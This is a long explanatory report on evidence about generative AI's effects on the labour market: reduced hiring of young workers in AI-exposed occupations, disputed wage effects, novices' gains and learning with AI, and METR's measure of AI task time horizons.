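The most detailed US evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in 2025 and revised in August 2026. The study uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the beta score of Eloundou and colleagues, and measured how employment changed after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

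Researchers found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Workers over 30 showed no comparable gap.

The study's main figure, a 19% gap, comes from comparing these two groups of young workers. For every 100 young people who worked in exposed occupations in November 2022, 89 did in June 2026. If young people's employment in exposed occupations had grown as fast as in less exposed ones, the number would have been 110. The shortfall is 21, or 19% of 110.

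The 19% is the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs that disappeared or an unemployment rate. More than half of the age group worked in exposed occupations at the start, but growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline, so total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by 1.9%. Young people who move from exposed to less exposed occupations also count twice in the gap, because they lower employment in one group and raise it in the other.

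By the current method, the gap has grown by 4 percentage points since July 2025, when it was 15%. Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13% and then 16%, but those figures aren't directly comparable because they came from a different method that adjusted for changes at each firm.

The gap is explained by firms now hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. This is what we would expect if firms respond to AI by not filling vacancies.

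Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared uses of AI classified as automation or augmentation in Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude. Their regression included both measures and total usage. Each additional standard deviation of automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower at ages 22 to 25 and 4 points lower at ages 26 to 30, with no significant difference for older workers. Augmentation had no significant relationship with employment among the young, but employment at ages 41 to 49 grew 2.4 points more for each standard deviation of augmentation.

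This contrast between uses supports the idea that AI is responsible, because a general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously vary with how people use Claude. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because chat logs are a poor measure of which occupations use AI.

### Rival explanations for weak youth hiring

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, not as estimates of what AI caused. To test other explanations, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for one characteristic at a time. The table shows the difference in employment growth between these groups for workers aged 22 to 25, at firms the researchers could follow from 2018. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

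| Adjusted for | Difference in growth, percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Economists at Google argued that this explained the weak hiring, as Lichtenberg recounts in *'It's not going away'* (2026). But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity hardly changes the result. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how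 higher rates affected office jobs.

Remote work may explain some of the weakness in junior hiring, because firms may be reluctant to hire beginners whom they can't train in person. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, and found that much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll records and still found a link with AI. The pattern also appears in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

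Many technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped hiring. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the gap, though, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

**A general hiring slowdown** hurts people who have just finished education more than people who already have jobs, because they still need to be hired. Hiring rates in June 2026 were still 8% below their pre-pandemic level, according to the Upjohn Institute's *New Hires Quality Index continues to climb* (2026). A slowdown could also hurt exposed occupations more, because many require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

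Adjusting for education halves the gap and leaves it only marginally significant. The pandemic disrupted schooling, so employers may find recent graduates less well prepared. But if AI is best at applying textbook knowledge, it may affect educated workers more, and adjusting for education would then remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The data can't easily separate the two explanations, because no more than 35% of workers have a degree in any of the least exposed occupations. Poorly prepared graduates can't be the whole explanation, though, because even among occupations with few graduates, youth employment fell in the most exposed ones and grew in the least exposed.

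### The decline before ChatGPT

Earlier trends are harder to account for. In the 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues said that exposure to AI had not meaningfully predicted young people's employment before language models were in wide use. In the revision, they report that the most exposed occupations did much better than the least exposed in the first months of the pandemic, then lost ground from mid-2020.

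By November 2022, the exposed occupations had lost the 13 percentage points they gained during the pandemic and returned to their relative position of 2018 and 2019. They have since lost about 17 more points. The researchers argue that the decline would have stopped at the old level if it were only the end of a pandemic boom.

That is a good argument against a simple return to normal, but the decline didn't speed up when ChatGPT appeared. The first 13 points took about 29 months, or 0.45 points a month, and the next 17 took 43 months, or 0.40 a month. AI could have become the cause just as the pandemic boom finished reversing, but a single slower change that began before ChatGPT would produce much the same graph.

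### Weaker patterns in national surveys

The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with a range from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. In the ADP records, the difference over the same period was 13.2 points.

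In professional, information and financial services, the two sources give similar figures, 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP records. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows youth employment growing faster in exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the difference. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, so some young people may have found jobs in exposed occupations at employers outside the sample.

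Using government records that cover far more employers, Census Bureau economist Lee Tucker found that early-career hiring in AI-exposed industries fell right after ChatGPT's release. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where Brynjolfsson and colleagues work, reports that after adjustments, some of that decline may also have begun earlier.

The payroll study is therefore strong evidence that large firms hire fewer young people for exposed office jobs than they used to, but weaker evidence about how much of the change AI caused. The 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

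### Recent graduates in the summer of 2026

If AI were keeping graduates out of work, their unemployment should have risen by 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer in education.

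Unemployment among young college graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because so many people finish college at once. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers. They also checked whether young graduates had fared worse than older graduates or young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in unemployment in any of these comparisons.

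Graduates who have given up looking don't count as unemployed, so Fairlie and Wu added those who said they wanted a job but weren't searching for one. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but again there was no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence that unemployment had risen more in occupations where remote work is common, which gives some support to the remote-work explanation.

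A survey of this size could miss a moderate effect. If it reaches 1,000 recent graduates in the labour force each month and 8% of them are unemployed, three months of responses might provide only as much information as 1,800 separate people, because many people answer in consecutive months. The margin of error for a comparison with the previous four summers would then be about 1.4 percentage points, and the survey would detect a true rise of about 2 points four times out of five. These inputs are assumptions, but they give a rough idea of the survey's precision.

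The result rules out the more dramatic predictions for the class of 2026. It is consistent with the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed. If nearly everyone who missed out on a job exposed to AI had stayed unemployed, the unemployment rate for the age group would have risen by several percentage points, and the survey would probably have shown the increase.

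### Anthropic's search for unemployment

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), both economists at Anthropic, studied workers of all ages in *Labor market impacts of AI*. They built a measure called "observed exposure", which combines what language models could do in theory with what people use Claude for, and gives more weight to automated uses. They found that unemployment has not risen significantly since late 2022 among workers in the most exposed occupations.

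Anthropic did find a possible effect on young people. Workers aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, according to City AM, a London business newspaper, but the result was only marginally statistically significant. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected a chart in which the labels for exposed and unexposed workers' job starts were swapped, TechInformed reports.

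McCrory repeated the analysis with newer data in July and again found no relative increase in unemployment among exposed workers (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, 2026). He also noted that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had weakened over the past year. It is unclear which result would suit Anthropic, which sells AI to employers but whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned of mass job losses.

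If the survey reaches 12,000 workers in the group exposed to AI and 12,000 in the comparison group, and 3.5% of each group are unemployed, the margin of error for the difference between their unemployment rates is about half a percentage point in a single month. Pooling many months reduces it, although shocks to particular occupations add uncertainty. A recession confined to office workers would be obvious in these data.

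A rise in unemployment confined to beginners would barely change the overall unemployment rate among workers exposed to AI. If young people make up 8% of the exposed workforce and their unemployment rate rises by 3 points, the rate for the whole group rises by only 0.24 points. The comparison also leaves out people who have never had a job, because the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in.

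The measure of job starts can detect an effect on beginners, but it is much less precise. If a 14% drop is only just significant, the true drop would have to be around 20% for the survey to detect it reliably. The estimate is compatible with anything from no change to a fall of more than a quarter.

### A complete count from Norway

In *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, Hernaes and Kostøl (2026) tracked early-career employment in Norway by occupations' exposure to AI. Their data covered all private-sector jobs, which avoids the problem of small or unusual samples. From October 2022 to February 2026, employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed.

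A complete count has no sampling error, so it would clearly show a gap close to the size of the one in the ADP records. The 0.2-point difference isn't good evidence of a small effect either, because occupations can grow at different rates for unrelated reasons. The Danish study also found no effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024.

These results make it less likely that generative AI reduces youth employment wherever people use it. AI could still explain the American gap, because American firms may have automated more or found it easier to change their hiring. The Norwegian figures also leave out the public sector, one of the areas where the American sources disagree.

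### Has AI held down pay?

Edlich and Slok (2026) concluded in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that AI has reduced wages instead of jobs. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wages in highly exposed occupations were about 6.5% lower after 2023 than if they had followed wages in other occupations. For example, a job that would have paid $50,000 paid about $46,800. They describe this as a 6.7% decline in wage growth, but their regression measures the level of wages.

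Slok and Edlich both work at Apollo Global Management, an investment company, where Slok is chief economist and a partner. Apollo earns money from investors, who have an obvious interest in the paper's claim that companies capture the gains from AI. In February, Slok still saw "no signs of AI in the incoming data", according to Fortune.

The estimate rests on few occupations. Edlich and Slok counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's measure, and only 11 did, Axios reports in *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). They report that the lowest-paid quarter of occupations lost the most, 10.7%, and that the highest-paid quarter had no significant loss. But with 11 occupations split into four pay groups, each group has only about three on average.

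Some of the paper's other results show how unstable the estimates for such small groups are. In the second-lowest pay group, the estimate implies that AI exposure reduced employment by 41%, which is hard to believe because the payroll records show no comparable drop. For all occupations together, the estimated effect on employment ranges from a 21% fall to an 11% rise. Edlich and Slok therefore can't rule out large job losses, and their claim that firms cut wages instead of jobs goes beyond their evidence.

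Their wage data come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a government survey designed to describe occupations at one point in time. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, asks how research on AI and wages should use this survey. Each year's figures combine answers collected from about 1.1 million workplaces over three years, so they show a sudden change in pay only gradually. Suppose an occupation's pay falls by 6% at the start of 2023 and stays at that level. If the three years count equally, the published figures show pay 2% below its original level in 2023, 4% below in 2024 and 6% below in 2025.

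This makes the survey a poor way to tell whether a change began with the arrival of ChatGPT. Its figures for 2023 include answers from 2021 and 2022, when pay was changing quickly for other reasons. For example, if restaurants raised cooks' wages after the pandemic because they were short of staff, customer service workers would appear to fall behind even if AI had no effect on them. The averaging could also hide part of a real effect, so the estimate is less reliable but not necessarily too high.

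Other studies of pay have found different results. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) used the same government survey and found wages 4.9% lower in occupations near the top of the exposure range than in those near the bottom. It also found starting wages 10.8% lower in job adverts and employment histories from Revelio, a data company, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the government survey alone.

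Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between exposure to AI and young recruits' starting pay in the ADP records. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was not specific to young workers. ADP's measure excludes bonuses and shares, so it could miss part of any change in pay in well-paid jobs. Researchers at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found no relationship between exposure and wage growth across 205 occupations. In the most exposed tenth of industries, average weekly wages had risen by 8.5% since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally.

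The evidence for an effect on wages is therefore weaker than the evidence for reduced youth hiring. AI may have a small effect on wages, but these studies disagree about whether it raises or lowers them.

### How studies of one labour market can disagree

The American studies disagree partly because they measure different things:

| Study | What it measures | Whose | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
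| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Number of jobs at ADP's clients | Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations | Workers of the same age in other occupations |
| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment | Graduates aged 22 to 25 | Earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Unemployment | Exposed workers of all ages | Less exposed workers |
| Edlich and Slok | Average wages | 11 occupations | Other occupations |

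The studies also define exposure differently. Edlich and Slok classify 3.7% of the American workforce as highly exposed, while 57% of the young workers in the ADP sample were in the two most exposed groups. The scores behind the two definitions correlate at 0.65, so each explains only about 42% of the variation in the other. Three weeks before publishing the wage study, Slok wrote in *AI Exposure* (2026) that there was no consensus on what exposure means.

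The choice of starting date can matter as much as the definition. In the ADP records, young workers in the most exposed occupations have lost about 30 points relative to those in the least exposed since mid-2020, but only about 17 compared with 2018 and 2019.

Even if they used the same definitions and dates, the studies could reach different conclusions about the same events. A hypothetical labour force has 10,000 people, all employed at first. Of the 1,000 aged 22 to 25, 600 work in exposed occupations and 400 in others. Firms then hire fewer beginners, and the number of young people in exposed jobs falls to 540. Of the 60 who miss out, 50 find work in less exposed occupations and 10 are unemployed.

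A payroll study would show that young people's employment had fallen by 10% in exposed occupations and risen by 12.5% in the others, a gap of 20% as Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure it. Youth unemployment would rise by one percentage point, which a household survey could easily miss, and overall unemployment by only 0.1 percentage points. None of these figures would show whether the 50 people who found other work were paid less or learned less than they would have in the jobs they missed.

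## Why junior workers are affected first

Youth employment has fallen in American occupations exposed to AI, and firms that adopt AI seem to hire fewer juniors than before. We might expect these firms to hire more of them, since beginners cost less and, in many experiments, gain the most from AI. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT helped weaker writers more than stronger ones, and Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers.

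### Novices gained most in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) is the best-known evidence that AI helps novices. It studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by online chat. The agents' employer, a large software company, introduced an AI assistant mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, about two years before ChatGPT. The assistant read each chat as it happened and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

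The company introduced the assistant gradually because agents first needed a three-hour training session and only two people could run the sessions. Managers also sent members of the same team at different times so that customers would not have to wait. In the average team, the share of agents with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had just got the assistant with agents who did not have it yet, after adjusting for each agent's usual performance and experience.

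With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, and customers were about as satisfied as before. The average hides large differences:

| Agents | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by earlier performance | 36% more problems resolved an hour |
| Highest fifth by earlier performance | No gain in problems resolved an hour, slightly lower quality |
| Less than a month in the job | 0.7 more problems resolved an hour |
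| More than a year in the job | No gain in problems resolved an hour |

Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

The researchers think this happens because AI spreads the practices of the best workers. The assistant's developer had trained it on past chats, marking those from top performers, so it could offer a new agent the kind of reply a top agent would write. Once agents had the assistant, weaker agents changed their wording more than stronger ones, and the two groups began to write more alike. Top agents had little to learn from their own methods, and the suggestions may have distracted them or led them to accept an easy answer.

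Access to the AI assistant was not random, so managers could have favoured agents whose results were about to improve anyway. But the gain was at least as large when the researchers used each team's start date instead of each agent's. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a newer field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found shorter chats and higher ratings, and signs that AI can disrupt the work of top agents.

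Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no data on whom the company they studied hired or what it paid its workers. They point out that a firm whose novices become more productive could hire more of them, or could look for AI that makes them unnecessary.

### Three ways to explain the puzzle

Unlike experiments that give everyone the same task, firms give junior and senior workers different tasks. A junior programmer may spend the week fixing small bugs while a senior decides how the system should work. AI may help the junior more than the senior with any given bug and still reduce the need for juniors, because it can fix many of those bugs on its own.

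AI may also let senior workers do without junior help. A senior analyst who hands data cleaning to a junior has to explain the task and check the result, much as she would with an AI agent. If the agent is faster and cheaper, she may stop asking for a junior. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a similar reason for hiring more experienced people. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes him saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", now that researchers no longer need large teams to run their experiments.

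A third possibility is that helping novices makes them easier to replace. If ten novice agents each resolve 36% more problems but the number of customer problems stays the same, seven or eight agents are enough. If a novice's good replies come mostly from the assistant, the company may eventually let the assistant reply by itself.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) combines some of these effects in a model of a firm whose output and wages stay the same. If ten juniors spend 40% of their time on tasks that AI takes over completely, six can do the remaining work. If AI also makes them 20% faster at that work, five are enough. But AI may also let juniors do some tasks that used to require a senior. If those tasks would keep one junior busy, the firm needs six.

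Only that last step increases the demand for juniors. Its effect is large if AI helps juniors much more than seniors, and small if seniors' advantage grows quickly as tasks get harder. The model leaves out the possibility that cheaper output brings in more customers.

The three explanations would leave different traces:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| AI takes over junior tasks | The tasks leave junior jobs, and AI completes them without a person |
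| Seniors need less help | The tasks leave junior jobs, and seniors do them with AI |
| Novices become easier to replace | Junior jobs fall most where AI brings novices closest to experts, and experience earns a smaller premium |

### Hiring at firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested their model, using LinkedIn profiles and job adverts covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These firms made up under 4% of the sample but had about 16% of its jobs.

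From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. It then fell behind at the adopting firms, by about 9% after six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. The main cause was slower hiring. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely than juniors elsewhere to leave or lose their jobs, and slightly more likely to be promoted.

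This comparison adds to the payroll study and its 19% gap by looking at what firms do with AI, not only at how exposed an occupation is. An earlier version, which the two economists presented at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), had the same main result. The May 2026 revision adds the evidence on tasks in job adverts.

Firms that adopt AI are larger than other firms and differ from them in other ways. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally, and again found a drop of roughly 9%. They also found no sign that junior jobs at adopters were unusually sensitive to interest rates. Their result could still be distorted by another change that affects only juniors, mainly at firms keen on AI. For example, these firms may also have become more reluctant to train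 beginners remotely.

The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have automated much. Automation alone therefore doesn't easily explain it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over junior tasks soon, though they can't test this with their data. If those firms expected too much of AI, the decline could be temporary.

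A second analysis measures time from each firm's first advert for an integrator. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the advert and was 8% lower eight quarters after it. There was no significant difference in the two years before the advert, which makes a general slump in junior hiring a less likely explanation.

The adverts give some evidence on why juniors lose out. After 2023, tasks exposed to AI became less common in adopters' adverts for juniors, but not in their adverts for seniors. So far, tasks typical of seniors have not visibly moved into junior jobs to replace them. The adverts don't show who now does the tasks juniors have lost. AI may do them alone, or seniors may do them with AI, which would be consistent with these tasks remaining in senior adverts.

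Even if AI caused the whole 9% drop at adopting firms, the shortfall would be about 1.4% of all junior jobs (9% of 16%) if adopters employ 16% of juniors, the same as their share of all workers. Other firms may also have hired some of the people who missed out. On the other hand, many employees use AI at firms that never advertised for an integrator, and counting those firms as non-adopters probably makes the estimated effect too small.

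Swedish employers have also adjusted mainly by hiring less. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study by Lodefalk and colleagues (2026) in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 5.5% in occupations highly exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones at the same employers. According to ProMarket, the change in layoffs and resignations among young Swedes was about a quarter as large as the change in hiring. Swedish law restricts whom firms can dismiss, but American firms, which have more freedom, show the same pattern.

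### Fewer juniors among Anthropic's recruits

At Anthropic, juniors made up 27% of technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell more slowly, from 21% to 14%. Token Runner reports that in April 2026 about a third of the company's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

Anthropic probably employs more junior technical staff than it did before, even though their share of technical staff has fallen. The company tripled in size, while technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total. If both changes cover roughly the same period as the fall in the junior share, then for every 100 technical employees at the start there are now about 275, and the number of juniors among them has risen from 21 to about 38. However, a much smaller share of openings now goes to beginners.

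Wallstreetcn reports that in January 2026, teams that used Claude heavily began to say they needed fewer juniors because it could do more of the basic coding and debugging. The change was especially sharp for performance engineers, who make software run faster. The number of juniors also grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work.

That fits the idea that AI takes over junior tasks, while Clark's account fits the idea that seniors need less help. Both can be true of the same team. But a well-known, well-funded company can attract experienced engineers it couldn't have hired two years earlier, so its share of junior engineers might have fallen somewhat even without AI.

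### When experts gain more

The support agents' assistant offered suggestions automatically, and the company had already defined what counted as a good outcome. An AI agent, by contrast, needs someone to specify the task and notice when the work goes wrong, which gives knowledgeable users an advantage.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand and judged whether the session had succeeded. A session counted as a "verified success" only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests.

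| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Failed without writing any code after the session hit trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% (everyone else) |

Experts also got more work out of each instruction, typically 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices. The differences in success persisted among sessions with the same kind and value of work.

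Expertise here means knowledge of the task's subject, not seniority. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation program must enforce counts as an expert. In sessions that produced code, users in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Most of the advantage of expertise came from moving beyond novice level, and experts differed only modestly from intermediate users. A junior worker with a working grasp of the subject may therefore do nearly as well as a veteran.

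Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected it or it corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert. The study is good evidence that experts get better results with agents than novices do, but it can't show that experts gain more from using them, because the data don't include what each person could have done without AI. If a novice would succeed at 2% of these tasks alone and an expert at 25%, an increase to 15% for the novice would be larger than an increase to 33% for the expert.

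*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring gains. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners business advice from GPT-4, and those with high revenue did better as a result, while those with low revenue did worse. The owners had to decide which advice suited their businesses, whereas support agents received suggestions for a specific customer's problem.

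Under the break-even formula for delegation, novices can gain either more or less than experts. They have more time to save, but they may also give worse instructions and need longer to check the result. AI helps novices most when it reduces the work without requiring much judgement from them. Anthropic's McCrory told Axios that the value of a research overview from Claude depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it.

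### Simple tasks as training

People usually gain that expertise by doing simpler work first. A junior lawyer who drafts fifty contracts learns which clauses cause trouble, and a junior analyst who cleans the data learns that departments define overtime differently. If AI does these tasks, the firm may save time now but have fewer people later who can tell whether the AI's work is right.

Juniors' simple work also covers the cost of training them. Suppose a junior costs a firm $80,000 a year, including the time seniors spend teaching, and produces drafts worth $80,000. The firm breaks even and the junior learns the trade. If AI can produce the same drafts for $10,000, the firm is in effect paying $70,000 a year for training. It may refuse, especially if a competitor could then hire the junior away. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite work by Garicano and Rayo on this breakdown of the implicit apprenticeship.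 The breakdown could reduce junior hiring even in firms that will need more experts in ten years.

### An experiment on learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before, and gave half of them, chosen at random, a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. The participants had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. They then took a quiz on the library without AI.

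The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without AI, according to InfoQ (2026). Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was largest on debugging questions. Participants without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to recognise errors.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

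| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

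People who asked the AI only about concepts finished quickly and scored nearly as well as the group without AI. But these groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners from the start.

InfoQ calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. The experiment therefore measures how programmers learn a new tool rather than how beginners learn a profession. Shen and Tamkin expect newer agents to reduce learning further because users can delegate more without thinking about what to ask, but they did not test this.

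The support agents, by contrast, seem to have learned from the assistant. When it broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before it arrived, and the improvement was larger for those who had used it longer or followed its suggestions more closely. An agent who is shown a good reply still has to understand the customer's problem and choose what to send, whereas a programmer can paste in finished code without doing either.

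Other experiments have found that improvements disappear when people lose access to AI. Shen and Tamkin cite Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" because non-technical consultants could do data science with it but not after it was taken away.

### The step from less practice to fewer experts

The main fear is that hiring fewer juniors now will cause a shortage of experts later. Researchers have measured lower junior hiring at firms that adopt AI, and weaker learning with AI in a session of about an hour. They have not yet followed juniors who trained with generative AI through the years it takes to become senior.

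*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines practice outside the laboratory and finds that newer cohorts of learners practise differently from earlier ones, in a style consistent with help from AI. Its tests make it unlikely that current skill alone explains the difference, but they do not establish that AI caused it.

In Anthropic's 2025 survey of its own staff, some engineers feared losing deeper technical competence or becoming less able to supervise AI, though staff also said they were learning faster. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a model by Ide and Marandon-Carlhian in which automating entry-level work interrupts the passing on of unwritten knowledge and can slow economic growth. The model describes a possible mechanism rather than an observed effect. A shortage of expertise might not develop if juniors learn in other ways or if future AI needs less expert checking.

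Few firms have described a new way to train beginners. Anthropic gives staff shares, tracks jobs at risk and moves people into new roles, but Wilmers and colleagues admit that none of these measures directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring. They write in their report, quoted by Token Runner, that "Employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with."

The law firm where juniors and seniors review AI drafts together has gone further by setting aside seniors' time for teaching. This resembles the more successful approaches in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, because the juniors have to work out why a draft is good or bad. It will take years to find out whether they learn to judge contracts as well as lawyers who started by writing them.

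## How fast AI is reaching complex work, and what forecasts assume

AI may do well next year at complex tasks it does badly this year. The best-known measure of this progress is METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR estimates its length. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score the answers, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026)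 sets out the curve in an analysis of its own modelling choices, and it simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The horizon for any other success rate is:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Assuming β is 0.6, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours and a 99% horizon of 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, but the calculation shows that the tasks a firm could leave unchecked are much shorter than a model's 50% horizon.

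Retrying helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, because a model may fail some tasks every time. METR tested GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always completed about a third of them, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at the mixed third has a 50% chance of success, five attempts would complete 66% of all the tasks, compared with 97% if every task had an independent 50% chance on each attempt.

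The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR times people who have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who knows the project might need much less time.

### Up to 27 hours in November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, or about sevenfold growth in a year.

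These capabilities "are getting harder to measure", in the words of the November report's full title. METR's earlier set of about 230 tasks had none longer than 30 hours, and by May 2026 METR considered any horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Excluding the tasks METR had made public cut the estimate from 12 hours to just over 7. The human times are also noisy, with only about 80% of individual timings falling within a factor of three of a task's true length.

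The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

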